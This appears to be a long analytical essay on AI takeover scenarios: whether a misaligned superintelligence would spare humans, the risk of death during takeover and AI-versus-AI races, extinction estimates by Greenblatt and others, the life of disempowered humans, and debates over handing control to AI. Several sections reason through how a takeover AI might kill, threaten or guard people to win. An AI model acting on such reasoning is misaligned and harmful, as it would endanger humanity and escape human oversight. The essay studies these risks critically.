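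Matolcsi's proposal has a modest aim. He would give the AI ten planets for leaving humanity alone, with a deduction for everyone it killed during the takeover. He would give it two if it permanently left some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran digital copies of their brains. He might add another ten for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind. He lists no reward for giving people a say in what happens to the rest of the universe.

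Matolcsi considered asking for more from an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. Simulators could guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals, but give it only a 50 per cent chance if it spared people and at most 25 per cent if it harmed them. Other readers objected that anyone with a computer could make such an AI a similar offer, so humans would have to make a better offer than everyone else. Matolcsi agreed that this part of the plan probably wouldn't work.

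The bargains also would not increase the total that humans control across all worlds, since each planet saved in one world would mean giving up more than one in another. If humans hardly ever succeeded, they would have almost nothing to trade with.

Distant beings' concern for humans could also leave humans worse off. If an alien civilisation would give up resources to save humans, an AI might obtain more by threatening to make humans suffer unless the aliens complied. Redwood Research thinks an AI is unlikely to want to harm people for this reason, but that the result would probably be worse than death if one did. Soares argues that sensible agents ignore threats, because giving in to one invites more. Matolcsi would let even the AIs that failed his test go on running, partly so that his offer wouldn't count as a threat.

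Another commenter warned him against making any firm promise now, because acausal trade could prove dangerous in ways that nobody yet understands. He agreed, and now promises to support the plan only if no serious new objection appears. Nobody would gain by threatening people if every distant agent refused to pay ransoms, but a single rich agent known to pay might be enough to make people worth taking hostage.

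## What could still kill people if sparing them is cheap?

A patient AI in control of the world would give up so little by sparing people that even a faint motive to do so might be enough. But that reasoning covers only deaths from the industrial expansion that would follow a successful takeover. People could also die earlier, while the AI was still trying to take control and sparing them could make it lose. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov places the remaining risk of extinction in this period, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

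### Killing people to win

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and the survival of humanity at *v*. If it spares people, it succeeds with probability *p*. If it kills them, for example by releasing a pandemic, its chance of success rises to *p* + Δ. Sparing people is worth *p* + *v* and killing them is worth *p* + Δ, so the AI spares them only if

*v* > Δ.

A patient AI that valued people at one millionth of everything would delay its expansion by thousands of years for their sake, but it would kill them all if that raised its chance of winning by more than one in a million. Redwood Research similarly concludes that a very small wish to keep people alive is unlikely to prevent such deaths, though a large one could.

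Δ depends mostly on how strong the AI is. If killing most people raised a weak AI's chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent, it would spare them only if it valued them at least a tenth as much as success. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or might kill them because it had no other way to be sure they were harmless. For a very powerful AI, he thinks the advantage of killing people would be negligible. Even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

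An AI with little time to act would also be more dangerous. One comment on *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that companies usually shut their models down fairly soon. A model that expected this might attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail, and might need to use or threaten violence to have any chance. A model that had escaped onto other computers could wait and improve itself, and might later take over without bloodshed.

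Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. In notes from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt writes that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one would benefit from mass death. An AI that won only partial control might kill people to keep it. But an AI that still needed human allies or workers would have a reason to limit deaths. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody.

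### Two AIs in a hurry

Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs as a group would lose almost nothing if they all delayed their expansion by a few days, but an AI that delayed alone might lose everything to the others.

For example, suppose two AIs, A and B, each have a million fighting machines, and each AI's industry doubles every month. A stops growing for three days to move people into shelters, and B doesn't. B then has 2<sup>3/30.4</sup> times as many machines as A, or about 1.07 million to A's 1 million.

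A simple model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War shows what could happen if they fought. Each side loses machines at a rate proportional to the number of enemy machines still working. It follows that *B*<sup>2</sup> − *A*<sup>2</sup> stays constant throughout the battle, where *A* and *B* are the numbers of machines on each side. When A has none left, B still has

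√(1.07<sup>2</sup> − 1<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.38 million.

A lead of 7 per cent therefore leaves B with 380,000 machines and no opponent. The next table shows each AI's expected share of all resources, with A's share first, assuming that the winner takes everything and that two equal sides each have an even chance of winning.

| | B pauses for people | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses for people** | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
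| **A rushes** | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |

Each AI gets more by rushing, whatever the other does. Suppose both value humanity's survival at a millionth of everything. They would rather both pause than both rush, because a three-day pause would lose them only about two trillionths of the reachable universe. But an AI that pauses risks losing half the universe if the other rushes, and neither would take that risk for something it values at a millionth. And if only one paused, people might die anyway, because the other's factories could still boil the oceans.

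Battles depend on much more than numbers, so a lead of 7 per cent might not decide one. How much a few days matter also depends on how fast industry grows. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on what American industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy would double about once a year with existing production methods. At that rate, a two-year head start would give an economy four times its rival's production, but a three-day pause would put A only 0.6 per cent behind, which luck could easily outweigh.

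A superintelligence would probably find faster methods, though. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explains that an early lead keeps growing if growth keeps accelerating. In the same three days, industry grows by 0.6 per cent if it doubles every year, 7 per cent if it doubles every month, and 100 per cent if it doubles every three days.

An AI that kept giving away part of its output would fall further behind its rivals than one that paused once. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months instead of every 12. After five years it would be a quarter of the size of a rival that had reinvested everything. He expects the countries and companies that own the machines to reinvest most of the output to stay competitive, and rival AIs would have the same reason to do so.

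The AIs could escape this trap by agreeing to pause together, if each could check that the other had paused. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that AIs can strike bargains unless their goals are directly opposed, but that they might divide up the universe and forget to include humanity. Another sees no reason why AIs would cooperate more easily than people do. Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, people would have less to fear from a race, and their survival would depend on what that AI wanted.

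### A second superintelligence

People who have built one superintelligence could build another. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would therefore have a reason to kill them even if it had no use for their atoms. Another superintelligence could compete with the AI even if humanity alone could not. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than watching them closely enough to prevent them from ever building a rival, particularly as they would be trying to avoid being watched.

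Shulman replied in the comments that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human. In his view, the guards wouldn't use much energy compared with people's own bodies, and they could also run the places where people lived. The AI would only have to make more copies of machines it already used elsewhere. Even a megawatt per person would be only a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

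Soares may well be right that killing people would take less effort than guarding them. But for an AI with the resources of a solar system, the difference would be so small that a slight wish to spare people could outweigh it. Shulman's reply is weaker early on, when an AI might have a few million robots and 8 billion people to watch. Even then, the AI wouldn't need to watch everybody, because building a superintelligence takes advanced chips and very large data centres, which the AI could seize first. People might eventually learn to build one with less hardware, but by then the AI would probably have plenty of guards.

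### Wishes that harm people, or that never get fulfilled

An AI could care what happens to people and still kill them. Christiano suggests that an AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might simply dislike humans. Redwood Research points out that people feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might end up with specific wishes about them, such as rewiring everyone's brain so that they strongly approve of it. A commenter on the notes expects that an AI with leftover wishes about humans would nearly always satisfy those wishes using few resources, for example by creating crude simulated people who constantly praise its work.

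Redwood Research thinks such wishes are unlikely to cause many deaths, partly because an AI that thought carefully about its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of living humans. That is plausible, but an AI might act before it had finished thinking its goals through.

People could also die because an AI slightly wants to save them but never gets round to it, which Redwood Research thinks is possible but unlikely. Someone who earns 50,000 dollars a year and values a cause at a millionth of their income would give it five cents, and hardly anyone would run an errand to do that. Redwood Research notes that people and organisations almost never act on such tiny priorities unless they fit with something they are already doing. AIs running a vast industrial expansion might be better at it, since they could give the job to one copy among billions.

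Much also depends on whether an AI would give people a fixed share or a fixed amount of its resources. The same commenter describes an AI that loses one unit of value for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from every star it uses. The lives of 8 billion people are then worth 8 million stars to it. The commenter assumes this would be enough to make the AI slow its expansion.

An AI's concern for people can seem large compared with one solar system but be far too small compared with everything else the AI could have. By Ord's figures, each second of delay puts more than 6,000 stars out of reach, so this AI would wait only about 20 minutes, which is far too short a delay to keep the Earth habitable.

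### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave numerical estimates of these dangers, assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over. Deaths include unwanted brain scans and any changes to people that they would consider as bad as death. Extinction means that everybody dies within 300 years because of the takeover.

The estimate begins with industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks it 85 per cent likely that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because others would reward them. In about 20 per cent of those cases the motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is then

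0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.

Greenblatt also sees a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, and so lowers the failure rate from 20 to 15 per cent. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives about 0.72, which leaves a 28 per cent chance that a large share of humanity dies. Greenblatt lowers this to about 25 per cent because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, and guesses that everyone would die in 15 of those 25 percentage points.

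| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Hostile motives towards people | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Total | 24%, or about 25% |

Adding the three figures gives a 24 per cent chance of extinction, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where more than one cause would be enough. If the causes are independent, the chance of surviving all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, which leaves a 22 per cent chance of extinction. The guesses are too rough for the difference to matter.

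In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The average death toll is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive. The notes don't derive the 35 per cent, but other figures in them lead to it. Industrial expansion kills 30 per cent of people on average. Half of that comes from the 15 per cent of cases in which everyone dies, so in the others it kills about 0.15/0.85, or 18 per cent. The takeover kills 25 per cent on average, which by the same method is 21 per cent in cases without extinction. Someone then has a 0.82 × 0.79 chance of surviving both, or 65 per cent.

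The next table changes the inputs to show which matter most. For simplicity, it assumes that industrial expansion kills everyone if and only if the AIs have no motive to spare people. This assumption reproduces Greenblatt's 15 per cent.

| Assumption | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's figures | 22% | 50% |
| Chance of a motive to spare people is 50%, not 85% | 54% | 70% |
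| Chance of a motive is 12.5% | 89% | 93% |
| Takeover has a 20% chance of killing everyone, not 5% | 35% | 58% |
| 60% of people die in cases without extinction, not 35% | 22% | 69% |

The chance of extinction depends above all on whether the AIs would have any motive to keep people alive. The death toll also depends heavily on how violent the takeover would be, which depends on how strong the AIs are and which plans they choose.

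### How far apart the estimates are

Other people's estimates vary widely, partly because they answer different questions.

| Whose estimate | What it assumes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | AIs have taken over | About 25% for extinction; half of all people die on average |
| Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* | AIs have taken over | About 50% that billions die |
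| Yudkowsky and Soares | Developers rush to build smarter-than-human AI | Nearly certain that everyone dies |
| Median answers to *Quick polls on AGI doom* | Someone builds AI with roughly human-level general ability | 15% for mass death; 15% for disempowerment without it |

These numbers are judgements, and nobody has measured anything that would settle them. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. In the earlier discussion below Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then cut this to about 20 per cent after further thought.

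In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page from the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone, though they don't claim complete certainty. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

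The commenter who described the AI with 8 million stars' worth of concern is nearly as pessimistic, and puts the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. That range includes AIs that spare people only in the hope of a reward. The commenter puts the chance of concern that comes from training at just 1 per cent, and argues that if developers could make an AI truly care about people, they could probably have prevented the takeover too, so a takeover would be evidence that the AI didn't care.

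This is a good reason to expect less concern for people from an AI that had seized power than from AIs in general. But 1 per cent seems too low. Developers might fail to make an AI obedient and still leave it with a slight preference for saving lives, which present-day language models show in their choices. Greenblatt's 85 per cent may be too high, since it relies partly on rewards from aliens or other distant beings, which are much more speculative than such a preference.

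The polls add little evidence. Only 12 people answered the question about mass death, and at most seven answered the one about disempowerment. The polls are more useful for showing how differently people use the word "doom". About 80 per cent of the 21 people who were asked what it means and answered did not count disempowerment as doom, so two people who both give a 15 per cent chance of doom may expect very different futures. One participant objected that disempowerment without death isn't stable, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead. That would be true under an indifferent AI, but much less so under one with even a modest reason to spare them.

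Greenblatt and Christiano say the exact figure makes little difference to their priorities, and Christiano considers the danger unacceptable whether the chance of billions of deaths is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Shulman thinks the figure matters a lot for what researchers tell the public, because most people care more about whether AI will kill them and their families than about who controls distant galaxies. He compares overstating the danger to a climate campaigner claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone on Earth.

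## Would people who were spared live good lives?

A superintelligence that spared people could look after them well with only a little more matter and energy, because it would already have the medicine and the machines. Nesov bases a hopeful picture of life after a takeover on this point in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*.

By Ord's figures, a patient AI would lose about 17 trillionths of the reachable universe by delaying its expansion for a month to keep Earth livable. It could then give each of 8 billion people a megawatt, about 400 times what a person uses now, using another 2 parts in 10<sup>31</sup> of the starlight within its reach. Making people comfortable would add about one part in 10<sup>20</sup> to what the AI gives up to let them survive. Nesov also considers the danger that a superintelligence would help too much, and expects it to leave people enough problems to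 give them meaningful challenges.

His argument needs several premises. The AI must have no use for human labour, and it must be so strong that it can make people harmless without treating them harshly. It must care at least slightly about their welfare. Nesov compares this to how most people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. They wouldn't want the octopuses to die out or suffer if they could prevent it safely while giving up very little. The AI must also keep that care as it changes itself and builds successors. This last premise is hard to satisfy over long periods. If the care had a one in a million chance of lapsing each year, it would be more likely than not to lapse within 700,000 years, though people alive at the time of the takeover would have little to fear from that.

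One commenter on the essay calls the arrangement a "very fragile equilibrium" because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less, and the AI would share power with them if it valued them slightly more. This objection is serious if the AI is impatient but weak if it is patient, because patience widens the range of values that would produce the arrangement. As a rough model, suppose an AI that values humanity at some fraction of everything it could gain will give up at most that fraction for people's sake. A patient AI would then keep people alive on less than a hundredth of all resources if it valued them at anything from 17 trillionths to one hundredth, a range whose top is about 600 million times its bottom. For an AI that discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, the range runs from 8 parts in 10,000 to one hundredth, a factor of about 12.

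In a reply to another reader, Nesov guesses at a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 2 per cent chance that people get a significant part of the reachable universe, and a 1 per cent chance that an AI warps humanity into something people would have rejected. That leaves a more than 75 per cent chance of a comfortable but powerless future.

Such a future might not include anyone alive today. Nesov uses "the future of humanity" to mean everything that develops out of present civilisation, including minds that were never human. He describes a stingy AI that lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives, beginning with a society of AIs pretending to be human.

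### Kept as a curiosity

An AI might also keep people because it found them interesting or because they were part of its history. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little good from either motive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page from the online companion to their book, they doubt that an AI would feel fascination. A chess program wins without anything like a human player's dedication, and a superintelligence could likewise learn about the world without curiosity. If it did value interesting things, it could use the same matter to build minds more interesting than ours.

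An AI that valued its history might be satisfied with records. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it preserving brains "in amber", or keeping a digital file of where each person's atoms used to be. It might occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting. In the most plausible survival story they know of, distant aliens buy a copy of the record and run digital humans in a sort of zoo for their own purposes.

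A curious AI might not need many people. A museum curator wants only a few good specimens of each beetle species, and dead ones are easier to store. A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen people can estimate the share of a country's population that holds an opinion to within about 3 percentage points, and would learn little more from a million.

One of Nesov's readers raises the possibility that an AI would want to see what people did next. Such an AI would value living people more than records, but its curiosity wouldn't make it prefer happy people. Historians find the First World War at least as interesting as the quiet years before it, and an AI that kept people for the sake of their history might be slow to prevent the next war.

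So the ease of keeping people comfortable helps them only if the AI wants them to be comfortable. Someone who keeps fish to watch them fight can easily afford a calmer tank but doesn't want one. An AI could be both curious about people and slightly fond of them. Its curiosity would then give it another reason to keep them, and its fondness would affect how it treated them.

### A reserve, an enclosure and an altered population

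In a reserve, the AI would leave people a territory, perhaps the whole Earth, and otherwise ignore them. Matolcsi's imagined simulators would reward an AI for roughly this. People would keep their languages, families, courts and elections. They would have plenty to do, since the AI would not grow their food or run their hospitals. They would also still have wars, dictators and diseases. North Sentinel Island is a similar case. India forbids outsiders to approach it, and its inhabitants have driven visitors away. The islanders live as they choose, but without vaccines or antibiotics.

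The AI would still have to stop people from building a rival, so it might ban advanced chips and whatever else it thought dangerous. People's economy would also be limited by the energy Earth receives, which is about 9,000 times what humanity uses. If their energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach that limit in about 900 years. The reserve might not last that long. Yudkowsky and Soares call being left alone "a fragile state of affairs", because the AI could always find another use for the land. People in a reserve would govern themselves in most things, but they would have the superb conditions that Nesov expects only if the AI also gave them its cures and tools.

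In a managed enclosure, the AI would provide those conditions itself. It would treat the sick, grow food and prevent wars, and people might live for centuries in better health than anyone has now. Nesov suggests that they might have no direct access to the physical world, so they couldn't damage anything outside the enclosure. They might live as software, for example. He adds that making people harmless in this way wouldn't require sinister changes to their minds.

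People who were spared would not have the final say over their own lives. They would be like animals in a zoo, where even kind keepers decide which animals breed, which move elsewhere and when to stop treating an old one. They might also lack a purpose. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) finds almost no satisfying answer to how people would remain useful to one another once machines had permanently replaced their labour, and thinks even their relationships seem uncertain.

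The loss of purpose may be smaller than it sounds. People still run marathons although cars exist, and play chess although programs beat them all. Few people today influence where civilisation is going. Most find their reasons for living in their everyday lives, and a child would still want her father at the school play. The loss would be greater for someone who wanted to discover what nobody knew, which the AI would already have done, or to change the course of history, which it wouldn't allow. Nesov also thinks that people with so few resources could never grow into the equals of the superintelligences in charge, even if they wanted to and had unlimited time.

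An AI might instead alter people to suit itself. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Elon Musk expects humans under superintelligence to become "like pet Labradors". Labradors are content with their lives partly because breeders chose dogs that enjoyed human company and fetching things. An AI could change people far faster, until they liked whatever life it gave them. Its care for them could then take the kind of distorted form that Soares fears.

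The altered people might be happier than anyone alive now and sincerely say so, but that would be poor evidence that they had good lives, because the AI would have changed how they judge their lives instead of improving those lives. They could lack curiosity, grief or ambition and never miss them.

Not every change to a mind is harmful. Someone who takes medicine for depression changes what they enjoy, but they choose to take it and can usually stop. Nesov similarly counts a change as warping only if people would not have wanted it on reflection. An AI that kept people as relics would protect their minds from being altered, but it might also forbid them to change their own society.

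### Is a kind master still a master?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told *Life* magazine that once computers got control, "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the owner was kind.

Sparrow relies on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. Republicans think people are unfree if anybody could prevent them from doing what they want, whereas on a common view of liberty they are free as long as nobody does. For example, a slave whose owner never gives orders is still a slave, because the owner could start at any time. Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of republicanism, says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices.

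Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax in a working democracy isn't arbitrary in this sense, because citizens can challenge it and vote out the government that introduced it.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only for people's good or only after asking them what they wanted. Power is compatible with freedom only if the powerful have to justify what they do and people can stop them when the justification fails. An AI might give excellent reasons for everything it did, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.

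The hardest case for this view is an AI that is certain never to harm people because it will never want to. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits, but he maintains that people would still be at the AI's mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it was *unable* to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he warns that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests. The AI in Matolcsi's proposal rewrites its own code so that it can never harm people. It would come closer to what Sparrow asks for, because it would impose limits on itself that nobody else could, but its idea of harm could still be wrong.

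Domination also affects daily life. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" of freedom, which citizens pass if they can look each other in the eye without needing to bow or flatter. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with an AI. They would try to please it as dogs please their owners, and they would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it would react. He thinks many women and employees will recognise the situation. The worry would probably fade after several uneventful centuries, but on the republican view that would not make people any freer.

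### Which losses would be bad?

Bales's distinction between domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement helps show what might be wrong with each kind of life. Bales mostly leaves open how bad these conditions are and takes no side on Sparrow's view, but he suggests that the harm depends partly on who loses control. A cruel dictator losing control of a society, for example, differs from a society losing democratic control of itself.

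Power over other people is not always bad. In an example that Bales takes from the philosopher Amy Allen, a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this and benefit from it, so the coach doesn't disempower them. Power looks illegitimate when its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without regard for them. A superintelligence would very likely have such power. Bales allows one exception, in which AIs that respect people set up institutions to restrain AIs that don't. People would then have some protection from arbitrary power, although they wouldn't control that protection themselves.

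Incapacitation would do the most direct harm, because people would lose the ability to build a good life. Disenfranchisement is harder to judge. If all 8 billion people had an equal influence on civilisation, each person would have little to lose, but humanity as a whole would lose a safeguard. Bales points out that people who care about humanity's survival currently make many of the decisions on which it depends.

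The next table applies the three conditions to the three cases.

| | Does the AI use its power over people? | Can people build good lives? | Do people decide the course of civilisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Rarely, mainly to stop them from building a rival | As far as their own skill and territory allow | Only inside the reserve |
| Managed enclosure | Constantly, though perhaps gently | Yes, if the AI's idea of a good life is close to theirs | No |
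| Altered population | Completely when it changes them, and perhaps seldom afterwards | Unclear, because the AI has changed what they want | No |

Bales says that an AI that shaped people's beliefs and preferences to influence civilisation would raise similar issues to disenfranchisement, even if people formally stayed in charge. For example, an AI could let the altered population vote on everything, because it would already have decided how they would vote.

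### Powers people already live under

A natural reply to Sparrow is that people already live well under powers they don't control. In an unusual version of this reply, Nesov argues that humans obey the laws of physics in every detail without being coerced by them, so a superintelligence could arrange the whole world and still leave people's decisions their own. He also thinks that humanity, if it survives, will live under superintelligent government even if there is no takeover and people build an AI that shares their interests.

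Unlike gravity, an AI could change its mind, and people might have to flatter it. The comparison with physics leaves out this difference, which is what worries republican political theorists. An AI would resemble physics only if it followed fixed rules that people could learn and rely on. People would be freer under such an AI than under one that decided each case as it pleased, so the comparison is more useful as a description of what to hope for than as a reason to expect it.

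Governments are a closer match. Hundreds of millions of people have grown richer and healthier under governments they couldn't vote out. Most people in countries without nuclear weapons rarely think about the countries that could destroy theirs. So people can be dominated, in Pettit's sense, and still have good lives. Sparrow is right that a friendly superintelligence would leave people unfree, but someone who also values health, safety and a long life could reasonably deny that its rule would be a disaster. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

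The same examples are much weaker evidence that an AI would treat people well. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, they have rivals abroad, and their leaders grow old and die. This gives rulers some reason to treat people tolerably, or gives people another chance when rulers don't. After a takeover by a single superintelligence, only the AI's own goals would restrain it.

Small children depend on their parents in a similar way. They can't resist their parents, and most do well because their parents love them. But courts and social workers can step in when parents are cruel, and children eventually grow up and leave. Permanently disempowered people would have nobody else to turn to and would never outgrow their dependence.

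### Handing over power on purpose

People could also end up in this position without a takeover, if they chose to let AIs govern them. Leaders of AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026. Mills, a reporter for the news site Axios, wrote on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expect people to give superintelligent systems authority over human affairs, and think that in many cases people should, provided they can do it safely. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars. They say it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and that it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse AI control once it can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone.

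Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

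Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that people should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which faster decisions could not justify either. In his view, the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by the report.

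Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Castro reports that he also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not be okay with a handover of society to AI. Neither man's view was far from Amodei's stated position, but Amodei accused rival executives, without naming them, of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

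Others disagree about whether people in the industry want a handover or only expect one. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) covers a lecture in which Ball said that people in the industry agree that AI will take over running society because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good. But Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

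Amodei's objection to autocracy is close to Sparrow's, since both hold that good results don't justify power that people can't check. But Amodei's distinction between AIs governing and AIs completing tasks may be hard to maintain. If AIs drafted the laws, forecast their effects and ran the ministries, elected officials might approve proposals they couldn't assess. People would then have lost control even though each AI was only completing a task. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who similarly fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

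Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that other leaders at Anthropic have endorsed a handover much more explicitly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. Mowshowitz also calls the Axios report's framing uncharitable, because AIs will obviously make some decisions and already do. But Mowshowitz objects that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems, and knows of no alternative to a handover that isn't at least as bad, except not building such systems. Sparrow, out of concern for freedom, had already urged people who think AI research might produce a superintelligence to reconsider doing it at all.

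## How good is a future in which humans hold a small share?

If a superintelligence left people in comfort, they would still have lost almost all of the reachable universe. Many might hardly notice, since they could raise children and write books without it. But some philosophers who care about the very long run think the loss could be nearly as bad as extinction.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated that probes launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies. Slower probes could reach fewer because space would expand further during the longer journey. The estimate falls to 762 million galaxies at 80 per cent of the speed of light and 116 million at 50 per cent. If each galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, 4 billion galaxies contain 400 billion billion stars, and people who kept only the Sun would have one of them. The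 same fraction of the world's yearly output is about one forty-thousandth of a cent.

Ord's total is higher, at 20 billion galaxies, partly because Armstrong and Sandberg included only bright ones. *A Map of the Universe*, a 2005 paper by the astrophysicist Richard Gott and colleagues, estimates that our radio signals will ever pass only about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars. That count, also higher, would make people's share five times smaller, which makes little difference to the dispute about what the share is worth.

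### One star on two scales

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell, MacAskill (2025) gives extinction a value of 0 and the best future that people could realistically achieve, roughly the best one in 10,000, a value of 1. A future has a value of one half if it is as good as a 50% chance of that best future and a 50% chance of extinction.

On one view, value grows in proportion to resources, so twice as many flourishing worlds are twice as good, however many there already are. On another view, value levels off, so the first flourishing solar system matters enormously and the billionth adds almost nothing. One simple formula for the second view is that *n* flourishing solar systems are worth 1 − 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>. The first is then worth 0.8, a figure MacAskill and Moorhouse use in their own illustration, and each further one closes four-fifths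 of the remaining gap to the maximum of 1.

The table assumes that people use what they have as well as anyone could, and that the AI does nothing good or bad with the rest.

| What people hold | Value if it grows in proportion | Value if it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| One solar system | 2.5 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 0.8 |
| Two solar systems | 5 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 0.96 |
| One galaxy | 2.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | Almost 1 |
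| A hundredth of everything | 0.01 | Almost 1 |
| Everything | 1 | Almost 1 |

If value is proportional to resources, people who were sure of a flourishing solar system should prefer a one in a billion chance of getting everything, even if losing the gamble meant extinction. The gamble would be 400 billion times better. If value levels off as resources grow, they should keep the solar system unless the gamble has more than an 80 per cent chance of success. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that preferring such long odds can seem fanatical. They point out that someone can judge a gamble to be better and still think it wrong to take it with other people's lives, but they accept that even judging it to be better seems wrong.

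The idea that value levels off also has problems. If it applies to everything of value anywhere, including any distant alien civilisations, then whatever people add is tiny compared with the total. A curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice value would again grow in proportion to what people add. To avoid this, someone has to count only the difference Earth's civilisation makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that a person who counts this way may prefer one option even when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. That is odd, but many people would find it easier to accept than the one-in-a-billion gamble.

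Someone undecided between the two views might average them, which gives the solar system a value of 0.4 if the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on both views. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that assumption because its consequences seem absurd. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone averaging in this way would then have had to give the proportional view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about a fixed number of lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the proportional view should have more influence than the simple average allows, though they don't claim to know how much.

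### MacAskill's two factors

MacAskill estimates the expected value of the future by multiplying two numbers:

chance of surviving this century × value of the future if we survive.

His illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80 per cent for the chance of survival and 10 per cent for the quality of the future if we survive. The expected value is then 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising quality from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. If the two figures were 99 per cent and 1 per cent, the ratio would be 9,801 instead of 36.

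MacAskill puts improving the future in the same range of priority as survival. He doesn't conclude that it deserves 36 times as much effort, because useful progress on it may be much harder to make.

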